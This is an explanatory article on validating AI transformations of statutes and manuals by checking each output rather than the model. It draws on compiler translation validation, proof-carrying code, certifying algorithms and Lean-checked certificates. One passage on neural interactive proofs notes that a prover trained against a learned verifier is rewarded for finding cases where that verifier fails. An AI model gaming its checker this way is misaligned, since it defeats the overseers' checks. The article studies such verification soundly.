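# Checking AI transformations of authoritative documents by validating each output instead of the model

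## What it means to check an output instead of its producer

The *authoritative text* of a statute, technical standard or official manual is the one version that counts, such as the act as the legislature passed it or the standard as the standards body published it. People usually read and use several other versions too. A *derived text* is anything made from the authoritative text by converting, updating, rewriting, coding or summarizing it, such as a web page with the current wording of a tax law or software that calculates what a taxpayer owes.

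Editors, lawyers and programmers have long made derived texts. Large language models can now make all of these kinds of text in seconds, and mostly do it well. Their errors matter because the authoritative text still binds people when the derived one is wrong. For example, a legal deadline still applies to a company that missed it because a web page gave the wrong number.

There are two ways to justify relying on a derived text. One is to try to show that its *producer*, the program, model or person that made it, handles every input correctly. The other is to compare that particular text with its source, without trusting the producer. The procedure that compares them and accepts or rejects the text is the *checker*. Blum and Kannan proposed the second approach for programs in general in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman applied it to compilers,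 the programs that turn human-written code into code a processor can run, in *Translation Validation* (1998).

### Why not prove the model right?

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a neural network follows a precise sequence of instructions like any other program. In principle, one could therefore prove theorems about the network itself, as people do for other programs, but its size makes this difficult.

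In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) calculate how many inputs a verifier might have to test. Verifying a model M means showing that its output has some property R for every input w in a set D (∀w ∈ D: R(M(w)) = 1). If D contains every string of up to n tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, its size grows like the vocabulary size raised to the power n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 20 tokens, about one short sentence, D contains roughly 10⁹⁴ inputs, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe. Statutes are longer still, running to thousands of tokens. A verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs must, in the worst case, test a fixed share of all the inputs in D.

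A verifier that looks inside the model can do better, but so far only slightly. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved some properties of how a model about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark on 1,280 fixed prompts. To do this, Somani had to remove the model's normalization layers and replace some of its attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in a text) with small programs, so the proof holds for the rebuilt model and not for the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that mathematical proofs about models cannot currently scale to large ones, and that no technique can yet ensure that AI systems are as reliable as critical uses require.

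Pnueli and colleagues observed that even a minor revision to a compiler means redoing its correctness proof, so proving a compiler correct tends to freeze its design. Developers replace language models every few months, but these changes don't affect a checker that looks only at the source and the output.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, found the two prime factors of RSA-896, a 270-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used the company's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), a small web page, lists the number and its two 135-digit factors. Anyone can multiply the factors to check the result, which takes a computer less than a millisecond.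 A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does.

Nobody has to read the software that Claude adapted. If it had a bug that led to wrong factors, the multiplication would expose them.

The P versus NP question asks whether a computer that can quickly check solutions to a problem can always quickly find them too. Most computer scientists believe that it cannot. In November 2026 Claude proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes that result as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. Output checking doesn't depend on the general answer. *Using Program Checking to Ensure the Correctness of Compiler Implementations* (Glesner, 2003) says the strategy makes sense whenever computing a result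 takes much more work than checking it, and one can find out whether this is true for each task.

For prose, the advantage of checking is less strict. Researchers on language models speak of a "generation-verification gap", and *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of the term. One is the computational gap, as in factoring. Another is the gap between recall and recognition, because it is easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it. A model that judges whether a summary matches a statute benefits mostly from the second gap, which psychologists and machine-learning researchers have observed as a tendency but which guarantees nothing in any single case.

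### The parts of a check

A checker needs an exact statement of what counts as right, that is, of the relation that the output must bear to its source. This is the *specification*. For factoring it takes one line: two whole numbers, both prime, whose product is the challenge number. (Multiplication alone confirms the product; a separate and also fast test confirms that the factors are prime.)

Write S for a source, T for a text made from it, and S ≈ T for "T meets the specification with respect to S". In 2009 Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gave the two kinds of trust exact definitions for compilers, and they carry over with a change of letters:

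- The producer is correct if, for every S and T, Produce(S) = T implies S ≈ T.
- The checker is correct if, for every S and T, Check(S, T) = accept implies S ≈ T.

The property in the second line is *soundness*, which means that the checker never accepts a wrong output. Soundness does not depend on the producer. A system that runs any producer and passes on only the outputs a sound checker accepts will satisfy the first definition, even if the producer is wrong half the time.

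A checker's soundness is still a claim about every input, so someone still has to prove it. Leroy notes that the gain depends on the checker being smaller and simpler than the producer. Almost any ordinary program is smaller and simpler than a large language model, but a second language model used as the checker, called a *language-model judge*, is not. To guard against this kind of problem, Blum and Kannan wanted a checker to run asymptotically faster than the fastest known way of doing the task, as Glesner explains. Such a checker cannot simply redo the task, so it is unlikely to repeat the producer's mistakes. There is no such assurance when one language model checks another's output.

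A checker can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* occurs when it passes a wrong output. For example, comparing only the last three digits of the product, as above, would falsely accept many wrong pairs of factors. A *false rejection* occurs when it rejects a correct output, and a sound checker cannot always avoid this. No procedure can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so a sound checker for compilers must reject any output it cannot show to match the source program, even though some of those outputs are correct. Soundness alone does not make a checker useful, since a checker that rejects everything is also sound.

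Bad design can also cause false rejections. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had language models write test suites for programming tasks. The suites accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs, because the models invented requirements that the tasks never stated. The same models did far better when they judged whether a given program was correct. Discarding every suite that rejected a program known to be correct cut false rejections from 58–92% to at most 5%, but only 5–39% of the suites remained. These models wrote each suite in one pass, without reasoning first. Reasoning first helped one of the two stronger models that Chen and colleagues tried on this task and had no effect on the other.

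The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for an acceptance to mean anything. It includes the checker and, less obviously, the specification, but not the producer. Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP comes with 73,000 lines in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof, and every step passed. But as 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proof, explains, Lean cannot check whether the theorem in those lines is the theorem in the paper, with the same definitions and no missing assumption. A person has to read the statement and decide. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of tasks in which models write programs that a machine then proves correct, found a handful of specifications so incomplete that a trivial program satisfied them, in some cases by returning a default value.

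When the checker rejects a text in Leroy's scheme, the system reports an error, which is an improvement because a silent mistake becomes visible. With a language model, the system can easily try again, since a second attempt usually comes out different. It can also send the failed text back to the model with the checker's reasons for rejecting it. *A benchmark for vericoding* used a loop of this kind, with a fixed limit on attempts, to translate specifications between programming languages. If no attempt passes, the text goes to a person. Whether the system saves any work depends largely on how many texts people have to handle, so false rejections matter even though they let no error through. Retrying also adds risk when the checker is unsound, because each new attempt is another chance for a wrong text to pass.

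### Five transformations of one clause

With factors the specification was the easy part. With law it is the hard part, and how hard depends on what the producer is supposed to do. Take an invented clause:

> An operator must report an incident to the regulator within 30 days, unless the incident caused no injury.

The table lists five things one might ask a model to do with it, starting with the one that is easiest to specify exactly. For the second row, suppose a later act replaces "30 days" with "14 days".

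| Transformation | What the output has to satisfy | A wrong output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversion of format, such as from a scanned page to a web page | The same characters in the same order | "An operator must report an incident to the regulator within 80 days, unless the incident caused no injury." |
| Consolidation: applying amending acts to obtain the current wording | The amendments made, and nothing else changed | "An operator must report an incident to the regulator within 14 days, unless the incident caused no serious injury." |
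| Plain-language rewriting | The same duties for the same people on the same conditions | "If an incident injures someone, you should tell the regulator within 30 days." |
| Formalization: putting the rule into logic or code | The right answer for every possible case | `must_report = not caused_injury` |
| Summary | Nothing false, and nothing important left out | "Operators must report incidents to the regulator within 30 days." |

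To check a conversion, a program can compare the two texts character by character, once someone has decided what to ignore (line breaks, page numbers, hyphens at the ends of lines). Checking a consolidation is nearly as exact, since the amending act supplies the new words. It is less exact when the instruction is unclear, for instance if "30 days" occurs twice in the section and the amending act does not specify which one to change.

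A plain-language rewrite is supposed to use different words, so comparing characters doesn't help to check it. The rewrite must keep the *legal force* of the original: who is bound, permitted or entitled to what, when and on which conditions. The version in the table turns a duty into advice by replacing "must" with "should", and any lawyer would catch it. A harder case is "If the incident caused an injury, the operator must report it to the regulator within 30 days." This is logically equivalent to the original, but it makes the exception for incidents without injury part of the main condition. In many legal systems, whoever relies on an exception has to prove that it applies. Under the original, the operator had to prove that nobody was hurt, but under the rewrite the regulator may have to prove that somebody was. Two competent lawyers could therefore disagree about whether the rewrite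 is correct.

Formalization comes this far down because its output may not match the source exactly, even though code is more exact than English. The line of code in the table contains an ordinary slip. "Unless the incident caused no injury" is a double negative, and the code drops one of the negatives, so it requires reports for harmless incidents and not for harmful ones. A single test case would reveal the error. The deadline is a worse problem because the clause does not specify whether the 30 days run from the incident or from the day the operator learned of it. A plain-language rewrite can keep "within 30 days" and the ambiguity with it, but code that computes a date needs a starting day. The programmer has to pick one, and nothing in the clause makes the choice right or wrong.

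Every statement in the summary comes from the clause, but the summary leaves out the exception. That matters little to a newspaper reader, but an operator with a harmless incident would file a report that no law requires. The specification for a summary therefore depends on who will read it and for what purpose, which the source text cannot settle. Missing items are also harder to notice than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, and models detected an item that did not belong six to seven times as often as they detected a missing one. A reviewer can point to a wrong item, but has to work out the full list again to find a missing one.

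Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, calls compilers "complicated programs with a simple specification", which is that the compiled code should behave as the semantics of the source program prescribes. The specification is simple because someone has already written a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each program in the language does. No one has written such a definition for the English of statutes and manuals, so checking a transformation of these documents requires a substitute for it.

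## How compiler outputs are checked one at a time

Programming languages have formal definitions, or come close, and since 1998 compiler researchers have used these to check individual compilations. Pnueli and colleagues called the method *translation validation*. After each run of the compiler, a program called a validator produces either a proof that the output is correct or a counterexample, a case where the output does something the original code would not.

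### From SIGNAL to C

Pnueli and colleagues worked on a compiler that translates SIGNAL, a language for control systems that run indefinitely, into C. Their example program reads a number, counts down from it to 1, and then reads the next number. Given 3 and then 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1.

SIGNAL produces each output in a single step, with everything happening at once. The C version needs several instructions for the same step. It tests whether the last output was 1 or less, reads a new number if so, sets the output, writes it and stores it for the next round. Most points in a run of the C program therefore have no counterpart in SIGNAL. The validator handles this mismatch in four stages.

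1. It puts both programs into a common mathematical form: a list of variables, a condition on the starting state, and a formula for which state may follow which.
2. It applies a definition of correct implementation. The C program is correct if every run of it, seen through a fixed mapping, is a possible run of the SIGNAL program. The mapping copies the values of the variables at one point in the loop, just after the output is written, and treats them as absent everywhere else.
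3. It proves that the definition holds. The runs are infinite, so it cannot compare them one by one. It is enough to show that the C program starts in a permitted state and that each C instruction corresponds to a permitted SIGNAL step (standing still is permitted). By induction, whole runs then correspond too.
4. It does all of this without human help, which means that it has to find the mapping by itself, along with an *invariant*, a set of facts that hold at each line of the C program and rule out states that can never occur.

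The fourth stage is the hardest. Pnueli and colleagues saw no chance of an algorithm finding the mapping and the invariant for two arbitrary programs. Their validator can work out both because this compiler always arranges its loops in the same order, from reading inputs to storing values for the next round.

The validator depends on the compiler structuring its output predictably, but not on that output being correct. If a new version of the compiler arranged loops differently, the validator would probably reject correct code. It would still not accept wrong code, because it has to prove that the invariant and the mapping fit the program it is checking.

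### Comparing the code after every pass

Unlike the SIGNAL compiler, compilers for everyday use optimize programs, and optimization makes the output stop resembling the input. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a validator for the GNU C compiler, GCC, which rewrites a program in up to thirteen passes. All the passes work on an intermediate language, partway between C and machine code, and GCC can save the program after each one. The validator compares each saved version with the one before it, so GCC needed no changes.

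The validator's main technique is to replace every variable by what it stands for. Suppose that one version of a program contains

`a = 5; b = a + i; c = i * a; return b + c`

and the next contains

`p = i * 5; q = 5 + i; return q + p`

The names and the order differ, but after substitution both versions return (5 + i) + (i × 5). Substitution is enough for code without loops or branches. To handle loops and branches, the validator pairs points in the two versions and collects the equations that must hold between their variables at each pair. It then simplifies the equations with the same rules of algebra that GCC uses. If any equations remain, it raises an alarm.

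The validator has to guess which branches match, based on the functions each one goes on to call, the serial numbers GCC gives to instructions, and line numbers from the original source. Necula expected this part to be the most sensitive to changes in GCC and the hardest to carry over to another compiler.

Necula ran the validator while compiling the Linux kernel and GCC itself, which has 5,909 functions. In the GCC run, the validator could not resolve 0.01% of the equations for the pass that reorders instructions, 0.1% for the pass that assigns variables to processor registers, 3.2% for loop optimizations, and 3.5% for the removal of repeated computations. There were so many equations that, for some passes, about one function in ten still set off a false alarm, and somebody has to look into each of them. The validator did detect two known bugs in an older version of GCC, but for one of them,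 in a program of only 100 lines, it also raised three false alarms.

Checking a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself. The validator has 10,500 lines of code, about as many as a single GCC pass, because it only has to check that a change is correct, not choose which changes are worth making.

Necula's validator shares some of GCC's assumptions. In one of Necula's examples, a loop writes to an array and also uses a global variable `g`. GCC reads `g` once, before the loop, because it assumes that writes to the array can't change `g`. A write past the end of the array could change it, but C doesn't define what such programs do, and many compilers make the same assumption. The validator makes it too, since it would otherwise reject ordinary optimizations. If a shared assumption were wrong, the validator would accept the resulting errors.

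### Refinement instead of equality

Programs like the one that writes past its array are a problem for any validator that requires identical behavior. Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1* explains that compilers often change the meaning of code, but in allowed ways. A validator therefore has to check for *refinement*, meaning that the new code does only what the old code allows.

The exact definition depends on the language. The intermediate language of LLVM, a compiler used for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages, has two main kinds of undefined result. One is *immediate undefined behavior*, such as dividing by zero, after which the program may do anything. The other, milder kind is *poison*, a marker that replaces a meaningless value, such as a sum too large for its type in an addition marked as never overflowing. Poison spreads through later arithmetic and becomes immediate undefined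 behavior if the program uses it to choose a branch.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement by three cases. For every input:

- if the source triggers immediate undefined behavior, the target may do anything;
- if the source returns poison, the target may return poison or any value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behavior;
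- if the source returns a well-defined value, the target must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behavior.

Suppose a function returns `x + 1 > x`, where x is a signed 8-bit number, from −128 to 127, and the addition is marked as never overflowing. A compiler might replace the whole function with `true`.

| x | Source: `x + 1 > x` | Target: `true` | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
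| −128 to 126 | true | true | same value, allowed |
| 127 | poison, since 128 does not fit | true | any value is allowed |
| poison | poison | true | any value is allowed |

The rewrite is valid, although an equality test would have rejected it because of the second row. Refinement also has a direction. Replacing `true` with `x + 1 > x` is wrong because, when x = 127, a program that used to return a well-defined value now returns poison.

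LLVM itself contained a less obvious error. The instruction `select x, y, false` returns y if x is true, and returns false otherwise. LLVM sometimes replaced it with `and x, y`, which gives the same result for all four combinations of true and false. But if x is false and y is poison, `select` returns false while `and` returns poison.

Legal text also leaves things open, but refinement does not carry over to it unchanged. The definition of C permits compilers to exploit its gaps, and programmers have no such permission from a statute. The clause in the previous section, for example, does not specify the starting day of its deadline. If programmers pick one, a court may later decide that they picked the wrong one.

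### Alive2

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) checks LLVM's optimizations for refinement. It turns the original and optimized versions of a function into one formula, which states that some input makes the optimized version violate refinement. An *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for such an input. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the rewrite is correct.

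When Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own test suite, it flagged 121 violations. Fifteen were errors in Alive2 or tests that were bound to fail under it. The team reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication. LLVM normally passed these tests because most of them only compare the optimized code with the text a developer expected. LLVM's developers now rely on Alive2 when they assess a proposed optimization, according to *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026).

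Lopes and colleagues wanted Alive2 to raise no false alarms, which is the opposite of the compromise that Necula made. When Alive2 cannot settle a case, it reports that instead of rejecting the code. Liao and colleagues list three limits that come with its design:

- The solver can run out of time. For whole numbers without a sign, (x ÷ y) × y ≤ x is always true, since division rounds down. With 32-bit numbers, Alive2 had not confirmed this after two hours. The solver breaks arithmetic down into circuits of single bits, and the simple reason why the statement is true gets lost among them.
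- Each proof covers one size of number. A rewrite that Alive2 has checked for 32-bit numbers might still be wrong for 64-bit ones.
- Alive2 checks loops only up to a fixed number of rounds, and any error that needs more rounds gets through.

Because of the third limit, Alive2 is not strictly sound. Lopes and colleagues measured how much this matters by picking 36 publicly reported LLVM bugs at random. Alive2 caught 29 of them. Of the seven it missed, one involved an infinite loop and another a loop of about 65,000 iterations. It missed the other five because of a simplification in how it treats memory.

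Coverage of real programs was much lower. The team compiled five of them, including the database SQLite, and ran Alive2 on about 24,400 changes that LLVM made to their functions. Alive2 proved about 22% correct and found 84 violations, mostly of the `select` kind. Another 22% timed out after a minute, and over half used LLVM features that Alive2 did not yet support. Raising the time limit to five minutes added less than 5% to the number of proofs. These figures date from 2021.

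### A language model that writes the proof

Wang and Xie (2024), in *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models*, trained language models to fill these gaps by predicting whether a rewrite is correct in the cases Alive2 leaves undecided. The best model was right up to 88% of the time on a test set of 80 rewrites. Today's models would surely do better, but their predictions still wouldn't prove that a rewrite is correct.

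In Trivet, a system by Liao and colleagues, the model instead writes proofs in Lean. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks the proofs and accepts or rejects them.

Trivet tries to prove and refute each rewrite at the same time. For the proof, an ordinary program writes out the theorem and splits it into cases. It settles the cases where the source is undefined or returns poison largely without the model, because the target may do almost anything in those cases. The model must then prove that the two values are equal in the remaining cases and that the target introduces no undefined behavior. Trivet also checks that the model has not changed the theorem, added assumptions, or left steps unproved. For the refutation, the model only proposes specific input values, and an ordinary program turns them into a proof that refinement fails.

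Liao and colleagues tried Trivet on 148 rewrites, half of them valid, drawn or adapted from real LLVM cases. It proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Half of the rewrites were stated for numbers of any size, which Alive2 cannot handle. Of the 30 valid rewrites with fixed sizes and no loops, Alive2 proved 20 and Trivet all 30, though the team had chosen half of those 30 to be hard for Alive2. On the easy half, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically needed about eight minutes.

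The one rewrite that Trivet could not decide replaces a loop that adds up n copies of x with the product x × n. This is correct for all ordinary numbers. But if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never runs and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The model did not propose that input in any of its five attempts, so Trivet reported the rewrite as unresolved and did not accept it.

When the problem was already split into cases, the model proved all 60 of the valid rewrites without loops. When it had to write whole proofs from scratch, it proved only 47. Proofs for those 47 rewrites cost an average of $13.23 from scratch and $1.47 with the cases prepared.

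Trivet covers only a small part of what compilers do. It handles integer arithmetic but not memory or fractional numbers, and it accepts only simple loops that the compiler replaces with loop-free code.

### When a language model rewrites the code

Ordinary compilers produced the outputs in all of these cases. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead. They gave an AI agent a function in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, and asked for a faster version with a proof that both return the same result on every input. The proof can use plain equality because the functions in the study have no undefined behavior to exploit.

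The agent found faster versions, with accepted proofs, for 156 of 189 functions. One function finds the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers by trying both to take and to skip each number, so the work can double with every number added. The agent's version instead fills in a table from the end of the list, and runs more than 4,000 times faster. The two versions have almost nothing in common as text, so a validator that pairs up their instructions would fail. Most gains were far smaller, with a median of about 12%.

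Tests would have been a weaker check. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the graphics-processor programs an automated optimizer had accepted. They also cite a false acceptance rate of 33.8% for a system that combines a formal tool with a language-model judge.

Few real applications are written in Lean, so the team also had agents translate existing programs into it from C, C++, Go and Rust. For 17 of these programs, the agent then produced 92 faster functions with proofs. But the translations themselves were only tested, not proved correct. Across 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. The proofs guarantee that the fast Lean program behaves like the slow one, so any differences between the slow one and the original program carry over.

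Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, used Alive2 to check a model's output directly. They trained a model to imitate Wyvern, an optimizer that delays computing a value until the program needs it. If Alive2 rejected a rewrite, the model received the error report and tried again. They observed no change in the accepted code's behavior, within the limits of what Alive2 can check. However, only about 10% of the test programs ran at least as fast as with Wyvern.

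### What the method needs

Translation validation needs a formal semantics for both texts, and even for compilers, agreeing on one took some negotiation. LLVM's official manual is in English. When Lopes and colleagues turned it into formulas, they found at least five possible readings of how `select` treats poison. Different parts of LLVM followed different readings, which caused some real programs to be miscompiled. The team had to explain the options to LLVM's developers and help them agree on one, and it contributed to eight corrections to the manual during the project. The developers had still not settled how to convert certain fractional numbers to integers in 2021, because every available answer made some existing optimization incorrect. Statutes contain many ambiguities of this kind, and people building a checker cannot get the text of a statute corrected as the LLVM team did with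 the manual.

The changes also have to be local. Necula compared the code before and after each pass, and Alive2 compares one function at a time, so most of the text is the same on both sides and the checker only has to check the differences. Necula's validator had the most trouble matching branches after loop optimizations, which can change the structure of the code. Consolidation resembles the easy passes, since an amending act usually changes only a few words. A plain-language rewrite changes every sentence at once, with no intermediate versions to compare.

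Finally, the component that decides whether to accept an output should be small. For this reason, Pnueli and colleagues split their validator into a complicated program that searches for a proof and a very simple one that checks it, which a person could almost verify by reading. In proof-carrying code, a related method, the producer supplies the proof. Alive2 has no such split, so its whole solver must be trusted, and while building Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make the solver give wrong answers. In Trivet, a language model searches for the proof and the Lean kernel checks it. The description of LLVM's semantics in Lean, which Liao and colleagues had to extend for this purpose, must still be trusted. If that description contains a mistake, the kernel could accept a valid proof about a language that differs slightly from the one LLVM compiles.

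## Outputs that come with a proof

Necula's validator for GCC had to guess which branches matched, although GCC had just rearranged them and could have recorded the matches. If the producer supplies such information with its output, the checker doesn't have to search for it. A *certificate* is extra data that lets a simple checker confirm an output. It moves work from the checker, which people have to trust, to the untrusted producer.

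### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) proposed that anyone who supplies a program should also supply a formal proof that it is safe to run. One use was packet filters, small programs that pick out the network packets an application needs. They run fastest in the core of the operating system, where a faulty filter could read or overwrite almost anything. A digital signature would show who wrote the filter but not that it is safe, because even a trusted programmer can make mistakes.

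Take an invented filter that reads byte 23 of each packet and keeps the packet if that byte equals 6. The method has five steps:

1. The operating system publishes a *safety policy*, which lists the permitted operations, the conditions for each, and what a filter may assume when it starts. Here, the filter may read only the packet, which begins at address p and is at least 64 bytes long.
2. A short program goes through the filter's instructions and builds a formula, the *verification condition*. Every instruction that reads memory adds the requirement that its address be readable. For this filter the formula is: "For every p, if addresses p to p + 63 are readable, then p + 23 is readable."
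3. The filter's author proves the formula by any available means and attaches the proof.
4. The operating system builds the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula.
5. If the proof passes, the operating system runs the filter as often as necessary, with no further checks.

The fourth step catches any tampering that would make the filter unsafe. If someone changes 23 to 80, the new formula requires p + 80 to be readable, and no valid proof of that exists. If someone changes 23 to 24 and adjusts the proof, the filter reads the wrong byte but still passes because it is safe. The policy requires only safety, so a filter that discards every packet would pass too.

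In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee wrote several filters in hand-tuned machine instructions. Each filter's proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones in the usual system, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. The proof checker was small, and Necula estimated that a simple version would take a couple of pages of code. He used the same checker for a second project with a different policy, replacing only the rules.

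Producing the proofs was the hard part. The author has to supply an invariant for every loop, and Necula doubted that proving large programs safe after they were written would work. A compiler that built the proof while translating seemed more promising. In Trivet, a language model now does this work.

### Certificates without formal logic

A certificate can be much simpler than a formal proof. Suppose a parliament wants to divide 200 committees between a morning and an afternoon session so that no member has two meetings at once. If a program reports only that this is impossible, its answer is hard to check.

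A *certifying algorithm* also returns the reason for its answer. Here the reason might be a list of five committees: Budget, Health, Transport, Housing and Energy. Each shares a member with the next, and Energy shares one with Budget. If Budget meets in the morning, Health has to meet in the afternoon, Transport in the morning, Housing in the afternoon and Energy in the morning, where it clashes with Budget. Starting with Budget in the afternoon leads to the same clash. The checker only has to confirm that the list has an odd length and that each of the five pairs shares a member, without looking at the other 195 committees.

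In mathematical terms, the committees form a graph, with a line between any two that share a member. A timetable is a *two-colouring* of the graph, and the list is an *odd cycle*. A timetable, if one exists, is its own certificate.

The program can produce the odd cycle with little extra work. It puts one committee in the morning and every committee that shares a member with it in the afternoon, then keeps alternating sessions as it works outwards, recording which committee led to which. If two committees in the same session share a member, the program traces both back to where their paths meet. The two paths and the link between the two committees form an odd cycle.

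The checker's soundness depends only on the fact that an odd cycle rules out a timetable, which takes a few lines to prove. The converse is also true. Whenever no timetable exists, the graph contains an odd cycle, so a correct program can always find a certificate. If the converse were false, the checker would fail to confirm some correct answers, but it would still never accept a wrong one. McConnell, Mehlhorn and others published a long survey of algorithms that produce such certificates in 2011.

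Glesner applied the idea to the stage of a compiler that chooses machine instructions. The certificate records the choices, and the checker repeats them and compares the result with the compiler's output. A faulty record cannot make the checker accept a wrong output, because the checker accepts only outputs it can reproduce by permitted steps, and those are correct however the compiler arrived at them.

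Some claims probably have no short certificate. Glesner's checker can confirm that the machine code is correct but not that it is the best possible, which would require showing that no better code exists. Most complexity theorists believe that the hardest problems of this type have no short proofs. Similarly, a producer can show that an act contains an exception by pointing to the line, but no single line shows that the act contains no others.

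### Models trained to prove their answers

A person designs each certifying algorithm for one problem. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead train a neural network to produce both the answer and the proof. The checker, which they call a verifier, is an ordinary program that a person writes and analyses. It may query the model several times before it accepts or rejects the answer, and it may choose the queries at random, so the theory allows a small probability of error.

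Write F(x) for the correct answer to a question x. Two different guarantees are involved:

- *Soundness*, with error s: for every question x, every answer y other than F(x), and every possible prover, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s.
- *Verifiability*, at level β: if x comes at random from a given distribution of questions, the model gives an answer and convinces the verifier of it with probability at least β.

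Soundness is a property of the verifier, so one proof of it covers every model, including models not yet trained and provers with unlimited computing power. Verifiability is a property of the trained model, and people estimate it from a sample of questions, like a benchmark score. A model that proves 96% of its answers on average may fail to prove its answer to a given user's question, and it may fail most of the time on unfamiliar kinds of question. The user then gets no accepted answer. Even on those questions, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is at most s.

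Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 4 and −5, for which 252 × 4 + 198 × (−5) = 18. The verifier checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so none can be larger than 18. For a wrong answer such as 9, no suitable pair exists because the left-hand side is always a multiple of 18, so s is zero in this case.

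A small network with 6.3 million parameters learned to find the divisor for pairs of numbers up to 10,000. Without any training on proofs, it was right 99.8% of the time. After training on examples of correct proofs, it proved only 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3%, but slowly. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples worked best. That network was right 98.6% of the time and proved its answer 96.0% of the time. The 2.6-point difference consists of correct answers that the verifier rejected for lack of a valid proof. The guarantee therefore came with some false rejections and slightly lower accuracy.

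Each network of this kind learns one task, which must have an exactly defined F. In theory, a vast range of tasks could qualify, since an interactive proof exists for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But nobody has defined F for the question of whether a paragraph explains section 12 correctly.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) considers tasks like this, where people cannot formalize the specification. The verifier is also a neural network, and it learns from labelled examples how to question the prover. This widens the range of tasks, but soundness then has to be measured instead of guaranteed. A verifier trained to be right on average may still fail in some cases, and training a prover against it rewards the prover for finding them. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore also study training for the worst case, though a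 finite set of examples can only show the worst case among those examples.

### Lean certificates for answers in prose

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses a fixed checker, the Lean kernel, on answers written in ordinary language. The kernel cannot check prose directly, so other components first turn the answer into numbers and lists.

Suppose a chatbot has to explain the reporting clause from the first section, which requires an operator to report an incident within 30 days "unless the incident caused no injury". The chatbot answers, "Operators must report incidents within 30 days, even if nobody was hurt." The system handles this in four steps.

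1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and gives each a weight. One claim is that operators must report incidents within 30 days, and the other is that this applies even if nobody was hurt.
2. A language model compares each claim with the retrieved source text and gives three scores that add up to 1, for support, contradiction and neither.
3. The system labels each claim as supported, contradicted, contested (both scores are high) or unknown (both are low).
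4. It releases the answer only if the supported claims carry enough of the total weight, and the contradicted and contested claims carry no more than a set limit, such as 5%.

In this example the source contradicts the second claim. If both claims have equal weight, the contradicted share is 50%, and the system withholds the answer.

The kernel checks that the scores add up to 1, that the labels follow from the scores, that the shares are correct and that the decision follows the rule. The main theorem is that a released answer never exceeds the limit for contradicted and contested claims. Its proof is very short because the definition of a certificate already includes the rule. Koomullil describes the theorem as a result about the gate, conditional on the scores, not about contradictions in the world.

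The collection has 22 types of certificate. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, and five of the remaining assumptions concern the behavior of models or people. Koomullil names each of these five and specifies the evidence that an organization using the system should keep.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Evidence to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `DecompositionOracle` | The list of claims means the same as the answer | How often the claims can be turned back into the answer on test cases |
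| `SignedSupportOracle` | The scores for support and contradiction are right | Agreement with experts on texts from the same field |
| `ParaphraseOracle` | Rewordings labelled as harmless keep the meaning, and those labelled as harmful change it | Agreement with reviewers' labels |
| `StepConfidenceOracle` | The confidence given to a reasoning step is no higher than its real chance of being right | Comparison with people's grading of the steps |
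| `IIDSamples` | Repeated answers from a model are independent of each other | Logs of how the system drew them |

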